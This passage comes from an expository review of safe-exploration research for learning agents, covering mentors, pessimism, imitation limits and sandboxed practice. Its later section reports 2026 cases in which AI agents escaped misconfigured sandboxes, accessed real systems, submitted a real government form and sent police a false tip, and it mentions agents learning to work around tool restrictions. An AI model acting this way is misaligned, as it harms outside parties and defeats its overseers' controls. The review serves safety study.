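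The wet clay at C5 is more dangerous, because every move from it slides the agent into the sea. Once on the clay, the agent would defer and the mentor would make the fatal move, so the agent would not have broken the rule. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a reason to stay off the clay. The copy in which entering the sea ends all reward is otherwise identical to the true world, so it includes the slide. If each step's reward counts for 99% of the one before, driving onto C5 is worth at most 0.01 in that copy, and the agent will choose any option with a better worst case.

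This caution weakens when the event is further in the future. If the slide took 200 steps, the agent could collect up to 87% of the maximum value before reaching the water. In an online post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) suggests counting "an action that will eventually cause E with at least probability p" as an event itself. The theorem then applies directly to that action, but checking for such an event may take more computation than the agent's models allow.

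An overseer who can spot danger in time may still be the better choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare blocking to keyhole surgery because it leaves the rest of a successful agent undisturbed.

### The price of so much caution

Nobody can run this agent in its general form, because it would have to weigh infinitely many possible programs. The calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models. The models must also include the true world, because the agent's caution depends on having a copy of it. The safety bound applies from the first step, but the agent matches its mentor only in the limit, with no fixed time by which it must do so. Finite-time guarantees require extra assumptions, such as the similarity between states that Plaut and colleagues use.

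Even with unlimited computing power, the agent might not be very useful. Cohen writes in the online account that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident that it is safe. The researcher Rohin Shah adds in a comment that such an agent may end up always deferring. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

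Recent worst-case agents show a similar trade-off on a small scale. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent chooses between two slot machines whose odds may change at every step, perhaps because an adversary changes them. It sticks to the machine with the better worst case, even if the other one keeps paying more. That is the right choice if an adversary may be setting the odds, but if there is no adversary, the agent wins less than it could. In another test, with ordinary random rewards, the agent does learn.

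Cohen hopes that much less pessimism than the theorem requires would prevent some bad behaviour. Suppose an agent thinks its reward might come either from its operators being satisfied or from someone pressing certain keys on a certain keyboard. If it gave enough weight to the keyboard theory, it might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still found the operator theory plausible would assign seizing the keyboard a low worst-case value, because doing so would displease the operators. For this, β only needs to be high enough to include the operator theory, which is probably fairly likely, whereas the theorem relies on a very unlikely copy. This argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter say that they have not settled the matter.

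### Imitations that cannot rule out strange behaviour

Language model developers have a more practical way to keep an agent close to what people would do. They first train a program to imitate people, then train an agent to earn reward without straying too far from the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in theory this can fail as soon as something happens for the first time.

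They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly the average evidence the agent's actions give that they came from the agent rather than the imitation. This time, their proof relies on copies of the demonstrator. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers many possible demonstrators, and each has a double who acts identically until some new event E and then pursues near-maximal reward. Both fit the demonstrations recorded before E equally well. If the double takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator must assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) once E happens.

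The agent can exploit this by switching to the reward-seeking plan. The switch adds at most about Δ bits to the total KL divergence, no matter how long the plan lasts or how firmly the real demonstrator would have refused. More demonstrations hardly help, because simple events keep happening for the first time. The complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

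Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for signs of this in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. Mixtral played both teacher and student in a conversation, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to switch to silence, and staying silent then used very little more. With 10 nats, it made the switch only partly. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the original model's conversations over those of the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time, and over those of the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

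A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for the agent to adopt a behaviour that the imitation would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a friendly student with repeated silence, so the model had probably overestimated how often people do it. The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and unlike what a teacher would do, but it is far from a clever plan for maximal reward, and the researchers say their models were too weak to test whether an agent would find such a plan.

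Their remedy applies pessimism to the imitation. For each action, a *pessimistic imitator* takes the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator gives. Suppose it has two such models:

| Action | First model | Second model | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 80%, and the imitator asks for help the other 20% of the time. If the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent with a finite KL budget then cannot take any action that the demonstrator would never take. The imitator needs help less often over time, as in the 2020 design. However, it is intractable, and in 2024 nobody knew how to approximate it well. An agent that stays close to human behaviour might also gain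 less from superhuman intelligence.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design, an agent that maximises its average expected reward instead of searching for a worst case. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models also include a possible reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose.

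A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Suppose a new situation has a probability p of bringing −L for ever and would otherwise be perfect. Its expected value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to hand over control.

The universal prior supplies these fears, because it always gives some probability to a world that turns terrible when a new event occurs. The simpler the event, the higher that probability. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant, then the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

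L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

Unlike the 2020 guarantee, this one has no probability of failing and does not get weaker as the true world becomes less probable in the prior. It also covers repetitions of E. If L is 100 times the minimum, the formula implies that the agent cannot cause any of the first nine occurrences of E, so it still cannot crush the turtle eggs after a mentor has done so once. There can be several mentors, and the agent learns to do about as well as the best of them, but all of them have to avoid E.

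Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of its first T steps. It achieves this by handing control to a mentor at random times, less often as it gains experience. Even so, if each step's reward counts for 99% of the one before, their schedule still puts mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

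The safety handovers are in addition to this. Their expected number is finite, but the proven limit on that number grows in proportion to L, and each extra bit needed to describe E doubles the required L. With K(E) + C = 20 and a starting probability of 0.01 for the true world, the limit is about 480 million steps.

This agent is not computable either, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it cannot be the first to do something that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors' ability. They also note that the agent might get around its constraints by building a successor without them, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

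## Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar states

A pessimistic agent asks for help when its worst case looks bad, but to find that worst case it has to evaluate every world it still considers possible. A simpler rule is for an agent to ask whenever its current state is unlike any it knows. The agent then needs only a memory of past states and a way to measure how far the current state is from them.

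### Distance as a measure of risk

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built this rule into a learning method called PI-SRL. The student keeps a collection of cases, each pairing a state with an action. In a new state s, it measures the distance to the nearest stored state and computes

risk(s) = 0 if that distance is below θ, and 1 otherwise,

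where θ is a threshold. If the risk is 0, the student takes the stored action. If it is 1, the teacher acts, and the student stores the teacher's action as a new case. A state counts as risky only because it is unfamiliar, so nobody has to list the unsafe states and the student doesn't have to enter one to learn about it.

In the first stage of training, the student copies the teacher until it rarely needs help. In the second, it adds small random changes to its stored actions and keeps those that seem to work better. It learns only from episodes that score within 5% of the best so far, and the teacher still takes over in unfamiliar states.

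García and Fernández assume that the teacher can demonstrate the task safely, though they expect its performance to be far from optimal. In unfamiliar states, its advice should make accidents less likely and lead the student back to familiar states. The advice only has to be safer than random exploration. García and Fernández also assume that similar states call for similar actions, that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, and that the familiar region contains no unsafe state.

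Asking for help makes a large difference even while the student is only copying the teacher. In a simulated helicopter task, a student that stored everything its teacher did had 600,000 cases after 100 episodes and still crashed constantly. Small copying errors probably added up until the student reached states the teacher had never been in. A student that let the teacher act in unfamiliar states learned to hover without crashing while storing at most about 50,000 cases.

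The other simulated tasks were parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, and running a company against five hand-coded competitors, where the accident was bankruptcy. In the car, helicopter and company tasks, students that made only small changes to their actions had no accidents in the second stage but improved little. Larger changes led to much better policies but also more accidents. In the car task, the student with the best-performing setting averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, about one in six. The method that won a 2009 helicopter competition scored slightly higher than PI-SRL at hovering but crashed more often. In the other three tasks, PI-SRL scored higher and had fewer accidents.

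The parking task shows how the student can outdo its teacher and why this is dangerous. The teacher always drove the long way around an obstacle. The student found a shorter path that passed closer to the obstacle, then an even shorter one on the other side, and eventually forgot the teacher's route.

Two further experiments tested what happens when the starting knowledge is flawed. In one, García and Fernández gave the helicopter student stored cases that sometimes led to crashes. The student still learned to hover almost optimally, but crashed more often while learning. With cases that led to a crash in nearly every episode, it improved somewhat and then stopped improving. In the other experiment, they tripled the random error in the car's steering after the student had finished copying. The car kept hitting the wall, even though the student added no changes of its own and the teacher was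 still there to help. The learned behavior was safe only for a car that steered as precisely as the one in the demonstrations.

The rule can also bring help too late, because the teacher takes over only after the student has reached an unfamiliar state. On the small island, the mentor's route follows the south shore, where one random change of direction takes the robot from familiar ground straight into the sea. García and Fernández acknowledge that a student whose familiar region borders an unsafe one will often enter the unsafe region while exploring.

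### Multiplying the chances of survival

PI-SRL comes with no proof that accidents will be rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out to find when such a proof is possible. In their model, the student observes a state x on each of T steps, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what it would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a in state x avoids catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The student's goal is to maximise the product

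μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T),

which is its chance of getting through all T steps.

Most learning theory adds up payoffs instead of multiplying them, and the average payoff can be high even when the product is close to zero. A student with a payoff of 0.99 on every step gets 99% of the maximum sum, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the student's, where the mentor's product is computed from the actions the mentor would take in the states the student meets. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the student asks for help to shrink towards zero as T grows. The student never observes a payoff, since in real life people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

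To apply an answer in more than one state, the student needs some link between states. The assumption that supplies it is *local generalisation*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in state x, then for some number L and any two states x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The left side is the change in the chance of survival if the student, in state x, copies the mentor's action from x′. With L = 0.5, copying an action from a state 0.01 away lowers that chance by at most half a percentage point.

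### Why occasional questions are not enough

Local generalisation limits the harm from each mistake, but many small mistakes can still be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a student asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the student almost certainly doesn't survive where the mentor is certain to.

The proof uses states drawn at random from a line of length 1, and two actions. It divides the line into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its ends. Since both actions are safe at the ends, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. A question in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

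Suppose T is a million, L is 1, the student can ask 1,000 questions and the line has 31,623 sections. The student can learn the safe action in at most 3% of them, so it has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action costs at most 0.0016% of its chance of survival and 0.0008% on average. Over a million steps, this leaves it with a chance of

exp(−1,000,000 × 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.0000079) ≈ 2%.

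The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and T. If there are too few, the student can ask in all of them. With a million sections, each mistake carries so little risk that even a student that is always wrong survives at least 61% of the time.

The result holds even if the student knows L and all the coming states in advance. It rules out a guarantee based only on the mentor's skill and the similarity of nearby states. Asking may still be useful in general, since few real mentors would change their answers 31,623 times along a line.

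### When the mentor's habits are simple enough to learn

The remedy is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules of the form "stop if the water is closer than c" have a VC dimension of 1. At any one distance, some rule requires stopping and another requires driving on, but no rule requires stopping at 2 metres and driving on at 1 metre. The mentor on the divided line needs a class whose VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

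A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are reasonably spread out, meaning that no region is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under some reference distribution. If an adversary can choose each state exactly, the proof requires a stricter condition: a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on even the best learner. For rules like the one about water, the Littlestone dimension is infinite because the adversary can keep picking distances closer to the unknown c.

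Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero. The student keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. On each step, it picks an action a from one of them and asks for help if

the distance to the nearest state in which it saw the mentor choose a is greater than ε.

To act without asking, the student must have seen the mentor take the same action in a nearby state, not just have been nearby itself. The student also asks at random now and then to keep the weights up to date.

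Learning the mentor's habits limits how often the student goes wrong, and the distance rule limits how much each mistake costs. Using ordinary sums of payoffs, the later version of the proof gives

total regret ≤ L × ε × (expected number of wrong predictions).

With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 20 wrong predictions, the total is at most 0.02. A smaller ε makes the student safer, but the student also has to ask the mentor for help more often.

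In the later version, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to worlds where an action affects all later states. They compare separate runs by the student and the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor ends up in Heaven and the student in Hell, the student's regret includes every reward it misses from then on. The student is never reset, starts with no knowledge of the environment, and may never see the same state twice.

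Plaut and colleagues split regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in those states. The student in the first model never sees a payoff, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that describe the chance of ending up in a particular group of states. They use this to show that the student's states stay close to the mentor's. Over T steps, total regret in rewards is then at most T + 1 times the regret in the first model. If the first model's regret is 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the student loses at most about 20 points out of a possible 1,000. This bound also requires the effects of actions to satisfy local generalisation.

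This appears to be the first proof that a student can earn high reward and outgrow its mentor's help in a world with unlimited states and permanent mistakes. But the student may need the help for a very long time. The share of steps on which it asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Without the constant factors, which can be large, this gives the following for a million steps:

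| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 50 | 87% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that recorded examples could replace many of the student's early questions.

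### A student only as safe as its mentor

None of these guarantees says that the student will survive. They say that it will do nearly as well as its mentor. Suppose that an ignorant mentor is safe with probability 0.999 on each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and a student with zero regret does no better. The table shows how good a mentor has to be:

| Mentor's safety per step | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps |
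|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

Low regret can become meaningless over longer runs, because the student's regret cannot exceed the mentor's chance of survival. After 10,000 steps with the first mentor, even a student that destroyed itself at once would have a regret of no more than 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. If there isn't one, they write, it may be better to avoid the application.

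As with the pessimistic agent, the mentor's ignorance does no harm if its habits happen to be safe. But in the first model, those habits must also be safe in states that only the student would reach. If the robot asks for help at C3, where the mentor would never have gone, the mentor might send it east into the well.

### When similar states are not equally safe

Suppose the robot is driving east towards the well in steps of 5 centimetres, and the edge is at 2 metres. Any step that starts beyond 1.95 metres ends in the well. The mentor doesn't know about the well but usually turns south before reaching it. The student asks for help unless it has seen the mentor choose the same action within 10 centimetres of its current position.

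If the mentor turns at 1.80 metres, the student is safe. If the student reaches 1.96 metres and considers driving east, the nearest place where the mentor drove east is 16 centimetres away, so it asks the mentor for help. Local generalisation holds with L of about 6.7, because the chance of survival changes by 1 over 15 centimetres.

If the mentor turns only at 1.95 metres, the student sees it drive east at 1.94 metres, treats driving east as familiar at 1.96 metres, and falls in. This breaks local generalisation. States just before and just after 1.95 metres can be arbitrarily close together, but the mentor's action in one is fatal in the other, so no value of L is large enough. A mentor that keeps its distance from danger gives the student room for error, even if the mentor doesn't know why it should.

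If the mentor also drives east into the well, local generalisation holds, because both actions in the inequality are "east" and their payoffs are equal. The student's regret is zero, but the mentor is not safe. Better similarity measurements would help the student only if it falls in and the mentor does not.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version of this problem. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, a description that treated size as an ordinary number would make the two spots look misleadingly similar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place the spots far apart, and that the student needs only the distances, not the description. But whoever supplies the distances must know that the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the sort of knowledge missing when a hazard is unmarked.

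The assumption seems hard to avoid. Plaut and colleagues show that without it, the student cannot avoid catastrophe even if the mentor's policy class is simple and the states are well spread out. A missing sensor also breaks the assumption. If the car cannot tell an ambulance from a van, it sees zero distance between them, so any difference in the right action is too large for the assumption to hold. The theory assumes that the student observes the full state.

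### A coin the student could not see

Real students also have only imperfect tools for judging whether a state is familiar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the student learned to run right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the student often jumped over it. The mentor was a second program, trained on the test levels.

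The student first asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual images, applied either to the screen or to the student's internal representation of it. Using the internal representation worked better, but only about as well as asking at random. Random questions probably worked because many came early in the level, while the mentor could still guide the student to the coin.

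To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first received the screen image, and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the student's internal representation, and asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The student's network had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because in training it could win by running right. Such a student cannot detect that the coin has moved, however low its threshold for asking.

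That result came from one game and one training method. But in Cai and colleagues' 2025 driving experiments, asking for help when a state seemed unfamiliar or risky also did worse than predicting the expert's interventions.

### A safe mentor who is bad at the task

Since the student in these proofs only imitates its mentor, nothing in them promises that it will do better. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, measures regret against the best possible policy instead. On each step, the student either acts or delegates, which means that the mentor acts in its place. The mentor has to be "ε-sane", where ε is now a probability:

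1. It takes only actions that do not enter a trap.
2. In every state, it takes an action that is best in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

A mentor can meet both conditions and still be bad at the task. Suppose there are ten harmless buttons, and only one gives a point. A mentor that presses buttons at random earns 0.1 points per step and is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. A student that always delegated would earn the same, so it would have no regret compared with the mentor, but it would earn 0.9 points per step less than the best policy. Once a student knows which button gives the point, it can press that one every time.

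The student can surpass the mentor because it uses the mentor to learn which actions are safe and its own experience to learn how much reward they yield. Under the first condition, any action the mentor might take is safe, even if the mentor rarely takes it. The second condition ensures that the best action is one the mentor might take, since otherwise the student might never find out that it was safe.

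The student starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor. It repeatedly draws one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, the student checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the student delegates to the mentor.

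Each delegation reveals at least a minimum amount about which hypothesis is true, which limits how many the student needs. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff η, or it might never dare to act on its own. With N hypotheses, the chance of dropping the true one is at most about ηN, while the limit on the expected number of delegations is proportional to

ln N / (ηε).

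With 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, the risk is about 1% and the formula gives roughly 460,000 delegations. Raising η to 0.001 cuts the delegations to 46,000 but increases the risk to 10%. Kosoy proves that, with suitable settings, both the average regret and the share of steps on which the student delegates go to zero as the student plans further ahead.

The main differences between the two approaches are these:

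| | Irreversible worlds (Plaut and colleagues) | Delegative learning (Kosoy) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret compares the student with | The mentor | The best policy |
| The mentor must be | Safe enough to be worth matching | Safe in every action, and sometimes optimal |
| The student learns from rewards | No | Yes |
| Number of possible states | Unlimited | Finite |
| The student knows in advance | A class of mentor policies | A finite list of possible worlds and mentors |

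Kosoy's mentor doesn't need to recognise danger either, but it must never enter a trap. Suppose it thinks the rotten boards over the well at C4 are solid, and crosses them on one trip in 1,000. Even this breaks the first condition, so the proof no longer applies. The student still treats everything the mentor might do as safe, and the boards are a shortcut. A student that imitated the mentor would cross them about as rarely as the mentor does, but one that looks for the best route among "safe" actions may cross them on its first trip without the mentor.

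## Who trains the safety teacher

Kosoy assumes a mentor that never enters a trap. Most of the other designs also start with a teacher that already knows something about danger, or put the burden of training one on others. CISR's teacher, for example, learned from successive students, and the Blocker learned from a person. But a teacher that learned about danger by trial and error once had to explore without knowing every unsafe state, just as its student does.

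### An argument with no first teacher

The argument has four steps:

1. A learner with no outside knowledge of danger cannot be sure of avoiding unsafe states while it explores.
2. To explore safely, it needs knowledge from somewhere else, such as a teacher.
3. A teacher that gained this knowledge by exploring was once a learner too.
4. If that teacher explored safely, it needed a teacher of its own.

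Repeating steps 3 and 4 produces an endless line of teachers. Any real line is finite, so at least one teacher in it must have knowledge of danger that did not come from safe exploration.

Step 1 is the Heaven or Hell problem again. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) likewise point out that, without further assumptions, a robot that does not know what its actions do has no first action that it knows to be safe. Step 3 is easier to avoid, because a teacher may never have explored. Someone may have told it that water destroys robots. Designers often leave open the question of how the teacher was trained. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers who start a student on a safe policy mostly neglect how anyone obtained that policy.

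### A guide trained where accidents are allowed

Yang and colleagues' method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), trains the teacher in a simulator or laboratory, where its accidents do little harm. The guide may do unsafe things there, but it receives a penalty each time. It has no task to complete, but it earns a small reward for the distance it moves on each step. Guides without this reward were also safe, but they explored a much smaller area.

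The student then starts on the real task with the guide's help. In the version that worked best, the student controls the robot at the start of each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe interaction and keeps control until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would likely choose. The bonus grows while the student is exceeding its safety limit and shrinks once the student is back within the limit, so the student can gradually stop imitating the guide.

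The guide therefore takes over after something unsafe has happened. This fits Yang and colleagues' definition of safety, which limits the expected total cost of an episode and allows a few unsafe actions. It would not work for the robot on the small island, which would already be in the sea when the guide took over.

The guarantee for the guide itself is a short chain:

cost on the real task = cost in practice ≤ limit in practice ≤ limit on the real task.

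The two inequalities are easy to arrange. The guide has to satisfy its limit in practice, and the designer has to set that limit no higher than the real one. The equality is harder because the guide must be able to take the same actions in both environments and observe everything that affects the cost. For example, a guide that must avoid a threat needs to know its own position and the threat's. It does not need to know where the goal is, so the same guide can help students with different goals.

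Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three navigation tasks, with ten runs each. The easiest had one hazard in a fixed place, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase that moved between episodes. Only SaGui and EGPO stayed within the safety limit throughout training. EGPO used an expert that had already trained on the real task, and its student was not safe without that expert. Students that started from scratch broke the limit early on, and in the hardest task they never became safe. Students that started from a safe policy and continued training did not stay safe either, apparently because the new reward soon changed their behaviour.

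The "real" tasks were also simulations, and the results leave out the guide's own training. Yang and colleagues argue that one guide can help with many tasks, so the practice needed per task becomes negligible. Their argument is about the amount of data, but it also applies to accidents. A guide that had 1,000 accidents while training and then protected students on 1,000 tasks would average one training accident per task, and none of those accidents would hurt anyone if the training took place in a simulator.

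Suppose the guide practised on a copy of the island without the well at C4. It had no accidents on the copy, so it expects none on the real island, and the equality in the chain is false. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that practice may provide no useful safety information if the costs change. A simulator lets the guide learn about a hazard without harm only if someone knew enough to include that hazard.

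### Practice grounds with ways out

A simulated robot cannot leave its simulation, but agents built on language models use real software, and some can reach the internet. Developers train and test these agents in *sandboxes*, environments meant to have no uncontrolled outside connections. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems during training or testing. These events are relevant to the assumption that practice is harmless, although neither company compares them to SaGui.

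In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review that found other misconfigured sandboxes. Models had made use of the mistakes but had not compromised any outside systems.

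Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September an OpenAI agent reached the web from a training environment that was supposed to be secure and offline. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases that the company considers much less severe than the July incidents and that had minimal real-world impact. In some of them, agents that were meant to have web access took unwanted actions on real sites. In one case, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model submitted a real government form after it lost the practice copy. In another, a model working on example tasks sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions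 ruled out steps such as logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms, so they were incomplete in the same way as the danger list on the small island.

Both companies responded by cutting off live internet access. Anthropic has done so for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, makes sandboxing the main protection during research.

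This removes the most obvious route to outside systems, but someone still has to find the others. After an earlier breach in July, OpenAI had cut the connections to its training environments to a few, kept for purposes such as logging. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found limited internet access through almost every remaining service. The builder of a sandbox needs to know every way out, just as a teacher needs to know every unsafe state, and can miss one for the same reasons. Agents that search for ways out also need a safe place to search, so the regress returns in a small way.

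Isolation can also make practice less realistic. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built for its agents. A form submitted to a stored page reaches nobody. Unless practice penalizes submitting forms as the real task does, an agent could learn that it is harmless. Practice can also teach other bad habits. Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*.

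This suggests that the more an agent can do with a computer, the more evidence developers need that its practice environment is harmless. None of this is an argument against training a robot in a physics simulator. Such evidence is expensive to get, and OpenAI reported in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays".

### Asking people about imagined accidents

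A teacher could also learn about danger without any accidents, if a person can recognise danger in a picture. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. A program generates examples of what an agent might do, a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The agent acts in the world only after this training.

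The program needs a model of the world to produce realistic scenes. It then looks for four kinds of behaviour to show the person:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree, because a label there will teach them the most
- behaviour they expect to be very good, in case they are wrong
- behaviour they expect to be very bad, because unsafe examples are otherwise rare
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

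The agent plans with a predicted reward, which in the navigation test was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If a step is unsafe with probability p and otherwise good, its predicted reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.

This becomes negative once p exceeds about 9%, so the agent would rather take a neutral step than accept a one-in-ten chance of danger.

In that test, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training, far from the trap, but in the upper right in the final test, so it had to go round the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Other methods asked the person only about places the agent had visited. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

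The experiment's setup makes this result less surprising. Reddy and colleagues arranged the map so that an agent in training would rarely come near the trap. They also gave ReQueST the rules of movement, so it didn't have to learn them, and let it simulate the agent anywhere on the map, even in places the agent could not have reached in one step. A program that knew the true labels stood in for the person. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

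A car-racing game, where unsafe meant leaving the road, was closer to a real application because the program had to learn its world-model from recordings of random driving. Reddy and colleagues admit that collecting such recordings may involve visiting unsafe states. They suggest reusing the model for many tasks, so that each task does not need new recordings, or training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead. Those failures still have to happen, and safe demonstrations give the program little basis for imagining accidents.

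Unrestricted scenes were essential for finding the trap in the navigation task, but in the driving game the method worked best when every scene followed the learned model, because unrealistic images were hard to interpret. A program that stays close to its recordings may never show a hazard that is missing from them.

Even so, this approach could greatly reduce the work of human oversight, which grows as catastrophes become rarer. A program that searches for bad behaviour can produce examples as often as the person wants to label them. In the driving game, leaving out the scenes that the networks predicted would be bad hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.

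On the island, this helps with a hazard that the teacher knows about but never thought to mention. If the program shows the robot at the open well at C4, the teacher can label the scene unsafe before any robot falls in. But if the teacher believes the rotten boards covering the well will hold, the teacher will label the scene "neutral". A picture of C3 will not show the turtle eggs under the sand. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may be unable to judge behaviour whose effects take a long time to appear, such as a sequence of drug treatments.

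### Growing outwards from safe ground

Bıyık and colleagues start from a region that someone has declared safe and let the robot extend it. They consider deterministic worlds, where an action in a given state always has the same result. The robot does not know most of these results, but it knows how to get from any state in the starting region to any other. It counts a new state as safe only if it is sure it can return to the starting region from there.

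To be sure about an action it has never tried, the robot relies on similarity. If f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s, then for some number L and any two states s and s′,

distance between f(s, a) and f(s′, a) ≤ L × distance between s and s′.

The same action from two nearby states therefore leads to nearby results. A similar rule applies to two similar actions from the same state. Each move the robot has made limits what an untried move could do. If every result that remains possible is safe, the untried move is safe.

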